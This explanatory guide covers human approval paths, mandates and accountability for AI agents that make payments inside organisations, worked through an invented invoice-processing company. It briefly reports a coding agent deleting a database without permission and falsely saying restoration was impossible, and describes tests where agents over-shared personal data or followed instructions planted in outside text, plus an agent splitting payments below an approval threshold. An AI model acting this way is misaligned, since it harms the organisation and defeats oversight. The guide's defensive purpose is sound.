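# Human approval of high-consequence actions by AI systems inside organisations

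## What an approval path is, and why unwritten limits fail with AI agents

An approval path is the route a proposed action takes through an organisation: the request, the rule that holds it for approval, the decision and who makes it, the execution and the record. Finance offices have long used approval paths for payments, and they now need them for AI agents too. An agent is an AI system that chooses steps and carries them out with software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. With the right tools, an agent can pay a supplier, change a live computer system, open an account for a new employee or alter a salary.

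Staff have always been able to take high-consequence actions wrongly, but organisations never wrote down most of the limits that stopped them. An organisation that gives the same work to an AI agent has to write those limits down and decide which actions a person must still approve.

### One invoice, from proposal to payment

Northmoor is an invented company that makes kitchen fittings. It pays 5,000 supplier invoices a month, about 200 of them for more than £10,000. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and proposes the payment.

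A packaging supplier bills Northmoor £18,400 for 4,000 cartons at £4.60 each. The agent finds an order for 4,000 cartons at that price and writes a payment request giving the supplier, order number, amount, bank account and due date. Separate software then compares the request with the agent's mandate, which is the written and technically enforced statement of what an agent may do, to what, up to what amount, with whom and until when. Northmoor's mandate sets a threshold of £10,000, above which any payment needs approval. It also sets an aggregate cap, which limits the total the agent may pay in a month or to any one counterparty (the outside party, here the supplier). Without the cap, the agent could make fifty payments of £9,900 without needing approval.

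The carton invoice is over the threshold, so the software holds it at a point called the approval gate. The request goes to the approver, the person with authority to allow or refuse it, who at Northmoor is the accounts payable manager. She looks at the invoice, the order and the delivery note, then approves the request, refuses it or sends it back with a question. If she approves, the payment system sends that amount to that account once and records the request, the evidence she saw, her decision and the time. The finance director is the process owner, which means he answers for the results of the whole automated process, including the payments that never reach the manager.

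In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends having a fixed script carry out critical tasks instead of the agent, because a script takes known steps under specified credentials and logs what it changed.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes sample code for a small approval gate. The program takes an expense claim, checks that the amount is above zero, posts a notice that the claim awaits approval and pauses for up to seven days. Further snippets add a reminder after four hours, an escalation to a manager after twenty-four, and an error that stops the claim if time runs out. The approval function takes the approver's name as an input but does not check that this person is authorised to approve claims or is someone other than the claimant, so the developer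 still has to add those checks.

Silence has to count as refusal. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which tells UK public bodies when they need the finance ministry's consent to spend, requires written confirmation and rules out inferring approval from a lack of reply. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends the same default for software, denying the action when the human supervisor is unreachable.

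### The older controls underneath

Northmoor's path copies maker-checker, an arrangement that banks already offer to business customers. The person who prepares a transaction cannot also approve it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citigroup, justifies the rule on the grounds that everyone eventually makes a mistake and a second person may spot it. ING's *The importance of the four-eye principle for transactions* (2025) describes two ways to set it up. A company can require a second signature from all its users, or it can let one group only initiate payments while another group signs them. The second version suits an agent well because the company can put the agent in the initiating group and give it no means of signing.

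Maker-checker is one case of a wider rule, segregation of duties. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks federal managers to separate authorising transactions from processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets, so that no one person controls all the key parts. GAO acknowledges that two employees can get around the rule by colluding. An AI agent can also undermine it by doing several jobs under one login. If Northmoor's agent could also edit supplier records, it could set the bank account as well as propose the payment. A manager who checked the payment against the supplier record would then be comparing the agent's work with itself.

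Delegation of authority settles who may say yes to what. It usually takes the form of a table. SPPA's *Scheme of Financial Delegation* (2026), from the Scottish Public Pensions Agency, includes these limits:

| Commitment | Staff at set grades | Heads of department and executive team | Chief Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts for supplies and services | Up to £50,000 | Up to £100,000 | Larger sums; between £1m and £10m, only with permission from the Scottish Government's Chief Financial Officer |
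| Consultancy | None | None | £10,000 to £50,000; above that, the Cabinet Secretary for Finance must approve |
| Countersigning travel claims | Up to £250 | Up to £1,000 | No limit |

The kind of commitment matters as much as the sum. A head of department who can sign a £90,000 supply contract cannot approve £11,000 of consultancy. A "novel, contentious or repercussive" transaction needs approval from outside the agency even when the amount falls within the limits. "Repercussive" means that it could set a precedent elsewhere.

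Even carefully written limits depend on a person noticing that a transaction is novel. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* defines such transactions as, among other things, activities that are new or unusual in nature or that the body has not undertaken before, and it says that applying the definitions takes judgement. HM Treasury issued a list of examples in April 2026 but said any such list is inherently incomplete. It leaves each body's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for the spending, to identify novel transactions.

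### What staff supply without being told

Suppose the warehouse sent back 1,000 of Northmoor's cartons last week because they were damp, and the credit note has not arrived. A driver collected the signature on the delivery note before anyone opened the boxes, so the invoice, the order and the delivery note all show 4,000 cartons, and Northmoor owes £4,600 less than they indicate. The clerk who used to handle this supplier would have known, because the warehouse supervisor complained to her about it.

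Job knowledge of this sort is the largest unwritten control, but there are others. A clerk hesitates over a sum that seems high for the supplier. She expects blame if the payment turns out to be wrong, so she keeps an email showing that it was approved, or refuses to proceed without one. When she is unsure, she asks the person at the next desk, which takes ten seconds. Northmoor's controls have depended on all of this for years, though no company policy mentions it.

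An agent with a valid login supplies none of it reliably. It may well flag an odd invoice, but that depends on the documents it can read and the wording of its instructions, and the same input can produce a different output on another day. It has no job to lose, and it knows about the damp cartons only if someone has recorded them in a system it can search.

The login itself is a weak substitute. According to GAO, managers convey authority to staff either by assigning capabilities to a person's credentials in an information system or by giving express approval, for instance by signature. A clerk's credentials can safely allow more than she is meant to do. The accounts system may let her pay anyone, but everyone understands that she won't. An agent, however, may at some point do anything its credentials permit. IMDA observes that current authorisation systems mostly use fixed, predefined scopes,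 while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the context and the risk. A credential that covers paying suppliers also covers the case of the damp cartons. That is why IMDA counts an action as unauthorised when the agent skips an escalation that company policy requires, which an agent can do with valid credentials.

Northmoor should write "ask if anything looks unusual" into the agent's instructions. But IMDA warns that such safeguards may be bypassed or "forgotten", and it prefers controls that block the tool call itself.

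In an incident in July 2025, an AI agent neither hesitated before acting nor consulted a colleague. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a database without permission. Replit restored the data from checkpoints (saved earlier states). According to a company spokesperson quoted by IT Brew, the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that restoration was impossible. An employee who had just wiped a database would probably have looked for someone who understood the backups. The software company PocketOS later suffered a deletion of its own.

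Unwritten limits also fail with people, who are not necessarily the safer choice in general. Maker-checker exists because clerks make mistakes and sometimes steal. With clerks, the limits tend to fail one invoice at a time, but an agent that misreads a supplier's price format can repeat the error on every invoice from that supplier before anyone looks.

### Recommending, acting, and when a person steps in

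How much this matters depends on whether the system recommends or acts. At Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, the system only recommends. Agents read tax submissions, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from, and designated reviewers make the final decision. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, lets an agent act. The agent runs the monthly payroll through to payment, within limits that the human resources director issues before each cycle. IMDA published both as case studies, but neither includes an error rate.

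If staff accept every recommendation an AI system makes, the system is in practice making the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. It leads to rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have led to refusal.

A person can also step in before, during or after an action. GAO calls approval beforehand a preventive control and review afterwards a detective control. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first, partly because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. Detective controls work only if the correction comes in time. At Northmoor, a manager who stops the carton payment before it goes out saves £4,600, while an auditor who finds it in next month's sample has to ask the supplier for the money back. Someone can also supervise the payment run and halt it,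 provided the run is slow enough to watch. IMDA warns that agents make decisions so quickly that it is hard to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of things that its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Human involvement bears on autonomy, and the framework sorts it into four levels:

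| IMDA level | When a person must approve | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | A clerk approves every match and every payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent matches invoices alone; a clerk approves all 5,000 payments and can stop the run |
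| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | A manager approves the 200 payments over £10,000 and deals with invoices that the agent cannot match |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit the actions afterwards | The agent pays everything; a clerk checks a sample the next month |

The choice between the second and third levels is largely about where to focus reviewers' attention. At three minutes each, 5,000 payment approvals take 250 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job, and nearly all the invoices are correct. If Northmoor reviewed only the 200 large payments, that would take ten hours at the same pace, or fifty hours at fifteen minutes each. But the other 4,800 payments a month would go out without anyone checking them first.

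One agent can work at several levels, because each action has its own level. Dayos, a software company in Singapore, has an agent for internal IT requests. It resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a selection of these is reviewed every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

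### What makes an action high-consequence

Dayos sorted its tickets by asking how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The first two questions are about an action's consequences, while the third is about the effort of reviewing it. A company that counts that effort when judging consequences may call an action minor because it is inconvenient to review.

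Size is the easiest part of consequence to write down, and the delegation tables already do it, but reversibility takes more thought. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. The security company Rubrik sells a product that rolls back agents' changes to files and databases, but its head of AI told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. Deleting a database that has a good backup may therefore do less harm than sending a modest payment to a stranger.

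The number of people or systems that an action affects can matter more than either. Suppose Northmoor's agent may accept an invoice that differs from the order by up to 1%, and someone proposes raising that limit to 5%. Raising it spends no money that day, but the new limit then applies to every invoice the company receives.

Legal effect is the easiest to miss, because a few words can create it. HM Treasury treats many acts besides payment as commitments that need consent, such as announcing a preferred bidder too early, opening settlement talks without an authorised mandate, or writing a letter of comfort (a written assurance of support to another party). When Northmoor's agent emails a supplier to accept a new price list, it spends nothing, but the email may bind the company to a year of higher prices.

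## Writing down what the system may do

Suppose Northmoor had set up its invoice agent by copying the login of a clerk who retired. The agent could pay invoices, but it could also amend purchase orders, add suppliers, issue credit notes and download every supplier's bank details, because the clerk had collected those permissions over twelve years. A policy telling the agent to "process supplier invoices" would remove none of them. To write a useful mandate, Northmoor has to start from what the agent can do and cut it down, in five steps:

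1. List every action that the agent's tools and credentials make possible, including those nobody intends.
2. Strike out what the task does not need.
3. For each action that remains, state the permitted objects, amount, counterparties, purpose and expiry date.
4. Mark each action as allowed, held for approval or forbidden.
5. Refuse whatever is not on the list.

### Listing what the agent can do

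Compiling the inventory is the first step and takes the longest. Whoever does it should copy the permissions from the accounts system's administration screen and the functions from each tool's documentation, because a job description covers only what somebody meant to allow. IMDA considers an agent riskier if it can change data as well as read it, or if it can reach systems outside the organisation, so the inventory should record whether it can do either.

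When an agent has a web browser, nobody can list everything it can do. An agent that works a computer through its screen and keyboard can do anything there that a person could, even if nobody has defined a tool for it. If Northmoor's agent collects invoices from supplier websites this way, it can also place an order or accept new terms of trade. Instead of listing every action, Northmoor could name the websites the agent may open and block the rest, or replace the browser with a tool that only downloads invoices.

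The rules also need to cover sequences of actions. Electronic Payments International points out that a sequence can create a risk even when every step in it is authorised. For example, if the accounts system lets users pay an invoice in instalments, the agent could pay the £18,400 carton invoice as two instalments of £9,200, both under the £10,000 threshold. It might do this without trying to avoid approval, simply because it has found that the software holds the full amount and lets the smaller ones through. Likewise, reading bank details and emailing suppliers are ordinary parts of the job, but an agent that can do both can send one supplier's bank details to another.

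Striking out an action means removing the agent's permission to take it. A note saying that the agent will not use the permission is not enough. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need a general web search tool because it already has up-to-date software documentation. Northmoor's agent does not need to add suppliers or issue credit notes, so both permissions can be removed. Some permissions are harder to remove because business software often grants them in bundles. If the only role that can request payments can also edit supplier records, editing has to stay on the list, marked as forbidden, and another control has to block it.

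The three markings in the fourth step should separate actions that staff tend to lump together. For example, "handle invoices" covers both starting an invoice and releasing the money. In PYMNTS's *Growth of AI Agents Puts Corporate Controls to the Test*, Kathryn McCall of the payments company Trustly asked whether a company's agent can do the first without being able to do the second.

The last step deals with actions the inventory missed. IMDA recommends denying by default any new action for which the organisation has no approval policy. This will annoy people when it blocks reasonable actions that nobody thought to list, but when they complain, Northmoor can add those actions to the mandate. If unlisted actions are allowed through instead, they may go unnoticed until an audit.

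### A mandate for the invoice agent

Northmoor's mandate might look like the table below. Every line expires on 31 December 2026, and after that date the agent can do nothing until the company issues a new mandate. The amounts are illustrative.

| Action | Objects and purpose | Amount | Counterparty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoices, orders, delivery notes, the returns log and supplier records, to establish what Northmoor owes | Any | Any supplier | Allowed |
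| Match | An invoice to an open order, to confirm price and quantity | Within 1% of the order | The supplier named on the order | Allowed |
| Request payment | The whole of one matched, unpaid invoice that has a delivery note and no open return, to pay for goods received | Invoice total up to £10,000, converted at the day's rate | An active supplier, at the bank account in its record | Allowed until payments without approval reach £40,000 to that supplier, or £4.5m in all, in a calendar month |
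| Request payment | The whole of one matched, unpaid invoice that has a delivery note but is over £10,000, past either cap or subject to an open return | Invoice total up to £100,000 | As above | Held for the accounts payable manager |
| Email | A query about a missing document or a mismatch, on a fixed template | None | The address in the supplier record | Allowed |
| Email | Any other message about an invoice | Any | As above | Held for the accounts payable manager |
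| Change | Supplier records, orders or the 1% matching limit | Any | Any | Forbidden |
| Anything else | | | | Refused |

The condition about open returns is meant for cases like the damp cartons. For it to work, warehouse staff have to log every return on the day they send the goods back. Otherwise the software finds no open return and pays in full. A line in a mandate often creates work for someone in another department, and it fails if nobody tells them.

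The purpose column is awkward because software cannot check a purpose directly. Northmoor makes "goods received" checkable by requiring a delivery note. This test is weaker than it looks, because the damp cartons also had a signed delivery note.

Under the £40,000 cap, the fifth payment of £9,900 to the same supplier in a month would go to the manager. No line covers an invoice above £100,000, so the agent cannot request its payment and a member of staff has to make it by hand.

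An earlier draft might have said "pay approved suppliers", which is too broad, though everyone in the office would think they understood it. Northmoor approved the packaging company as a source of cartons, but this line would also let the agent pay it for consultancy that nobody ordered, send it a deposit before delivery or pay the same invoice twice. The line also leaves open who approves suppliers, so if the agent can add a name to the supplier list, it can approve the companies it pays.

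Northmoor's own rule, "payments over £10,000 need approval", has less obvious gaps. An £18,400 invoice could be paid without approval in two instalments of £9,200. Whether a $12,000 invoice needs approval depends on the exchange rate and on whether anyone told the software to convert the amount to pounds. The rule also doesn't specify whose approval counts, so a language model might accept an email from a supplier's salesman claiming that "your finance team has approved this". The mandate applies the limit to the whole invoice, in pounds, and names the post whose holder must approve it.

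An easy way to find such lines is to have two people who did not write the draft use it to sort twenty old invoices. If they sort an invoice differently, the wording needs more work.

### Keeping the limits outside the prompt

A mandate is easiest to put in the agent's prompt, the written instructions that its model receives with each task. It is also weakest there, because the model receives the prompt alongside everything else, including documents that outsiders wrote. IMDA adds that such safeguards tend to vary from user to user, while an organisation can define a system-level control once and enforce it everywhere.

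IMDA, Google and two other Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the results support this caution. In one test, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and, in a significant number of cases, included personal details that the applications did not require. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes thought the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it should pass on everything it had, although IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not be the real explanation. In another test, the agent had to talk to outside chatbots, and the testers planted harmful instructions in a chatbot's replies. The agent sometimes followed these instructions and opened web addresses.

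IMDA's account gives no failure rates, and it concerns form-filling rather than invoice processing. But the second result should worry anyone whose agent reads invoices, because an invoice is also text from an outsider and can contain the sentence "our bank details have changed, please use the account below".

Northmoor can set its limits in three better places. The first is the agent's credentials. If they don't allow the agent to edit supplier records, nothing written in an invoice can make it do so. The second is the tool the agent uses. IMDA recommends tools that accept only strict input formats, and Northmoor could build a payment tool that accepts only an invoice number. The tool would look up the amount and the bank account itself, so the agent couldn't supply a different account. The third is the system that receives the request. Northmoor's bank can refuse to release any payment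 that only the agent has signed, whatever happens inside Northmoor's software.

Some developers want a single checkpoint in front of all the tools. *Faramesh* (2026), a technical proposal for one, calls it an action authorization boundary. No action can run without passing through it, and the same action under the same policy and in the same state always gets the same decision. The state includes the totals that count towards the caps, so a request for £9,900 can pass on the 3rd of the month and be stopped on the 20th, after the supplier has had four others like it. If the totals on record are the same for both requests, the decision will be the same however persuasively the agent describes the second one.

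Fixed rules cannot express every limit. For instance, no simple rule can identify whether an email accepts a supplier's new price list. IMDA accepts that another model may work better than a fixed rule where a risk is hard to define, and it advises adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is not certain to hold. Northmoor's mandate avoids this problem by allowing only template emails and holding all others. The prompt should still describe the limits, so that the agent wastes less time on requests the software will refuse.

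Northmoor then needs to try to break the limits it has set. IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions work. In one of its case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts from across the company's business areas. The testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts could not see, and compared the answers with those given to an authorised account. They also gave the agent partly correct details of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. A finance team could similarly ask for a forbidden payment change in ten different ways, using a test copy of the accounts system.

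### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, the Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll, writes the agent's mandate into a digital credential. Before each pay cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that is valid for that cycle only. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the government-mandated contribution rates, and the limits and eligible categories for expense claims. It also caps the single bank transfer that covers everyone's pay at the total of base salaries plus a margin.

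The agent sends every action through a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's hardware that other software cannot tamper with. The hardware compares the action with the credential, blocks anything out of scope and logs the attempt. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside the sealed area, and the agent sees only reference codes, so a malicious document cannot get it to reveal them.

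Requiring fresh authority every month is the part most worth copying, and it needs no special hardware. If the director does nothing, the agent has no authority to run the next payroll. The ceiling is a less precise control. For a payroll of £400,000 with a 5% margin, it would allow an error of up to £20,000, as well as any mistake that overpays one employee and underpays another by the same amount. The other limits in the credential may catch some of these errors, but Northmoor would also want a check on each person's pay.

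### A login of its own

All of this depends on the software being able to identify the agent making each request. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, tying that identity to a person or department, and issuing all such identities from one central register. The log should also record whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular employee, because this may change from one task to the next.

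If Northmoor's agent used the accounts payable manager's login, it could both request a payment and approve it. That would defeat the maker-checker control, and the log would record the approvals as the manager's.

Banks have the same difficulty with their customers' agents. In November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, advised consumers not to give agents their login details. According to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he said that a bank cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following instructions. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would show the bank who the agent is, whom it represents and what it is authorised to do.

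Another IMDA rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. This is a sensible limit, but it still allows an agent to have more authority than it needs. The retired clerk's login would satisfy this rule, since she did hold all those permissions. IMDA therefore adds that authority should cover only what the task needs, last for a limited time or session, and not be transferable. The limit on transfer matters when an agent can start other agents to help it, because each helper should need its own grant of authority.

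Authority can also lapse between a request and its execution. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* observes that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, while an agent that has no way to escalate the problem carries on. Suppose Northmoor's agent requests a payment on 30 December, but the bank processes it on 2 January, after the mandate has expired. Or suppose the manager approves a payment on Tuesday and the purchasing department suspends the supplier on Wednesday. Northmoor's software should check the mandate when the request arrives and again just before the money leaves.

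### The MAS white paper

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial institutions and technology companies published a design for checks of this kind in a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means the moment when an agent is about to act, as opposed to a review before launch or an audit afterwards.

Under SAFR, each action an agent proposes comes with a structured record, the "governance envelope", of the action, the reason for it and the evidence behind it. For the carton invoice, the record would show that the agent proposes to pay the packaging supplier £18,400 because the order and the delivery note match. Four components then handle the request, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains.

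The agent identity component runs first. It matches the request to a registered agent and checks the request against that agent's registry entry. It stops any request from an unknown agent, even if the payment is reasonable.

The controls repository comes next. It is the institution's rulebook and can hold company policies, regulatory requirements, product-specific rules and mandates from users. Northmoor's repository would supply the £10,000 threshold, the two caps and the condition about open returns.

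The disposition engine applies those rules to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which Fintech News Singapore describes as letting the action proceed while flagging it for monitoring. The carton invoice is over £10,000, so the engine escalates it. Northmoor might use "observe" for a first invoice of £600 from a new supplier. Observing can be useful while a company is learning how an agent behaves, but the money still goes out, so Northmoor should not use it for anything it could not reverse.

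The audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. The software can add entries but not rewrite them, and any tampering leaves traces.

An institution can install SAFR by building agents that produce the record before each action, or by placing a gateway between its existing agents and the outside systems they call. A gateway suits a company that bought its agent from someone else, though it can stop only the calls that pass through it. With either method, the engine can make the wrong decision if its facts are wrong. If the agent misreads an invoice for £18,400 as £1,840 and the engine takes the figure from the agent's record, the payment falls under the threshold and goes through without anyone seeing it. The engine should therefore fetch the amount, the order and the supplier's status directly from the accounts system.

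SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what MAS may require later. Participants have applied it to payments and treasury operations, where agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates, and the paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and others. Their involvement suggests that companies can build the design, but is little evidence of how many wrong payments it would stop.

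MAS is planning a trial closer to Northmoor's situation, in which an agent would monitor a company's cash and upcoming payments and decide when and where to move money. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that the company would set the mandate, while the bank would set its own controls and decide the terms on which it accepts each instruction. The bank's controls could then stop a payment that the company's mandate allowed by mistake.

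### How the scope widens

A mandate can become inaccurate within months even if nobody edits it, most obviously because the system is given new tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that makes adding one fairly easy. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it allowed no MCP connections in the first phase. It then began work on a way for developers to connect only to approved servers. Existing tools can also gain new functions. If the supplier of Northmoor's accounts software adds a refund function to its payment tool in a routine update, the agent may be able to issue refunds the next morning.

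The pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines agents that come inside purchased software to the vendor's own product, because the vendor may never have tested what they do across other systems.

Shared credentials widen the scope in a way that is harder to notice. If another team borrows the invoice agent's login for a reporting job and gets IT to let that login export the staff list, the invoice agent can export it too. A token (a string that software uses as a password) with overly broad permissions was also involved in the PocketOS deletion.

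Standing approvals can also come to cover more than the person giving them intended. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command, which then runs without further prompts. A developer might approve a command that fetches documentation from a website, and that approval might then cover a later command that begins the same way but also writes a file. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval when a command looks suspicious or materially riskier, but this depends on the software detecting the risk. Approvals that last only one session, CodeBuddy's default for file edits, reduce this risk.

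Model updates are harder to notice because the system's permissions stay the same. A new model may start paying in instalments in its first week, even though the old one may never have tried it. At PwC Singapore, the team that built an agent for drafting reports also watches for model changes and puts updates through a formal change process, so that users do not have to deal with them.

IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance what triggers a new review. Its list includes model updates, modified tools, changes in the business, unusual or declining performance, and new regulation. Prompt refinements can have a lighter review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. The lighter review is safe only if the system's limits are set outside the prompt. If a company has written its payment threshold into the prompt, editing a sentence can change what the system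 may do.

For Northmoor, the triggers would include a new supplier category, a change of bank, the purchase of another company, and any request to let a second team use the agent's login. People forget to report such things, so a script should also compare the agent's actual permissions and tools with the inventory every night, and suspend the agent if they differ. The expiry date covers whatever the script misses, but only if renewal means doing the inventory again. If the finance director signs the old document with a new date, the agent keeps every permission it has gained since October.

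## Who answers for an approved action

The finance director signs Northmoor's mandate, and the accounts payable manager approves each payment the software holds. Suppose she approves the carton invoice, and three weeks later Northmoor learns it has paid £4,600 for cartons it had already sent back. Her name is the only one on the payment, so the investigation will start with her and may well end with her. But several other people contributed to the payment, and some of them could have prevented the mistake more easily than she could.

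### What each person can know and stop

| Role | At Northmoor | Can know | Can stop | Can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The buyer who ordered the cartons; the agent only submits the payment request | What the company needed and what price it agreed | The order, before it goes out | A genuine order at the agreed price |
| Approver | The accounts payable manager | What her screen shows, plus whatever she has time to look up | This one payment | Making the agreed checks, and refusing if one fails |
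| Process owner | The finance director | Volumes, staffing, complaints and past errors | The whole process | The rules, the time approvers get, and the payments that nobody reviews |
| Builder | The IT team | How the agent reads invoices and what the approval screen leaves out | A new version, or the agent's access | An agent that works as tested and a screen that shows accurate data |
| Vendor | The suppliers of the AI model and the accounts software | How its product works and what the latest update changed | A faulty update | Whatever the contract promises |

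When a clerk prepared Northmoor's payments, two people could answer for each one under maker-checker. The clerk could explain why she thought the invoice was right, and the manager could explain why she agreed. Now that an agent prepares the payments, the manager tends to take on the clerk's share of the responsibility without anyone deciding that she should. IMDA holds that an organisation using agents, and the people in it, remain accountable for what the agents do. Northmoor therefore has to assign the clerk's share to someone. The buyer can answer for the order, the warehouse supervisor for the records of deliveries and returns, and the IT team for the matching.

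Someone can have to answer for a loss without being to blame for it. The finance director could not have known about the damp cartons, but as process owner he still has to explain the loss, get the money back and change whatever allowed it to happen.

IMDA gives an example of how an organisation might divide the work among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the route for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the policies and report faults. The list does not mention approvers. They would presumably count as users, but none of the users' listed duties involves refusing an action. A company that adopts this list should add approvers and state that they have the authority to refuse.

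PwC Singapore divides responsibility more finely for its report-drafting agents. The "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the application, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access rights and controls. The AI Factory, which built the application, answers for its design, guardrails and monitoring. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

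This arrangement is useful because the specialists answer for the draft in front of them and leave the model to the people who can change it. Their job is easier than the Northmoor manager's, though. A specialist can rewrite a bad paragraph, and a mistake in a draft does little harm until someone uses it. The manager can only approve, refuse or ask a question, and the money is sent if she approves. IMDA's account also includes no figures on how many errors the specialists catch.

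Vendors need separate treatment because Northmoor can only instruct them through a contract. IMDA recommends checking what the contract says about security, performance and data protection, and reconsidering the deployment if the gaps leave more risk than the organisation will accept. It also suggests asking for technical features such as logs of every tool call. If the vendor can't supply them, the organisation can look elsewhere or give the agent less sensitive work. Northmoor might also ask for two weeks' notice before the accounts software gains any new payment function. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, so even with good terms Northmoor would probably bear most of a large loss.

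### An approver with forty seconds

The manager may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The operators received much of the blame, although they had acted on what the panel showed them.

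Elish worked from the histories of a few well-known accidents, which show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. The idea doesn't excuse every operator, since some have the time and information to prevent an accident and fail to use them. Whether Northmoor's manager is in a crumple zone depends on what she could have done.

Suppose 90 requests are waiting on the afternoon of the payment run, and she has an hour before the bank's cut-off. That gives her 40 seconds for each. At three minutes each, the queue would take four and a half hours. She can see that the supplier, quantity and price match the order, and she may have time to open the delivery note. She does not have time to ring the warehouse, which is the only way to learn about the damp cartons because nobody has logged the return. She has the authority to refuse, but with nothing wrong on the screen, she would have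 to pick invoices more or less at random, and suppliers would complain about the late payments.

The manager can fairly answer for approving an invoice whose price plainly differed from the order, but not for the cartons. The warehouse didn't log their return, and the finance director allowed 90 requests under a one-hour deadline. If the company disciplines the manager and changes nothing else, the next manager will approve the same kind of invoice.

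There is still a good argument for naming one person as the approver of each payment. When five people share a duty, each can assume another has done it. Being named also helps the approver, who can tell an impatient colleague that she has to sign for the payment and wants to see the delivery note first. US law similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports.

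Psychological research gives this argument qualified support. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learned of this before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their decision. People who knew the audience's views tended to shift towards them, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done.

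Northmoor's manager knows that the people she answers to want the payment run to finish by four o'clock, so having her name on the payment may make her more likely to approve it. Her name will make her more careful only if she has time to make the checks, evidence she can inspect, and a finance director who accepts refusals and the delays they cause. He should also judge her on whether she made the checks, because even a careful approver will sometimes approve a payment that turns out to be wrong.

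The finance director could take responsibility for the part he controls by setting a minimum review time per request and having the software carry any leftover requests over to the next day. He would then answer for the late payments, and the manager would no longer have to choose between checking invoices and meeting the cut-off.

### The decision record

An investigator can reach a fair conclusion about any of this only if someone has kept the facts. Northmoor's record for the carton invoice might contain the following:

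| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent proposed | Pay the packaging supplier £18,400 for invoice 7731, to the account ending 204 |
| Who or what proposed it | The invoice agent, version 3.2, under its own login |
| Rule | Mandate of 1 October 2026: payments over £10,000 go to the accounts payable manager |
| What the approver saw | Copies of the invoice, order, delivery note and returns log as her screen displayed them; the returns log showed nothing |
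| Who decided | The manager's full name, her own login, and her authority on that date to approve up to £100,000 |
| When | 13 October 2026: arrived 09:05:00, opened 15:12:10, decided 15:12:50 |
| Decision and reason | Approved: "Price and quantity match the order" |
| What the bank did | Paid £18,400 to the account ending 204 on 14 October, with the bank's reference |

Systems get the fourth field wrong most often. Many save a link to the supplier record instead of a copy. If someone changes the bank account in November, an auditor who follows the link will see the new account and may conclude that the manager approved a payment to the wrong one. The copy should also come from the approval screen, because the manager can't answer for a document the system held but never showed her.

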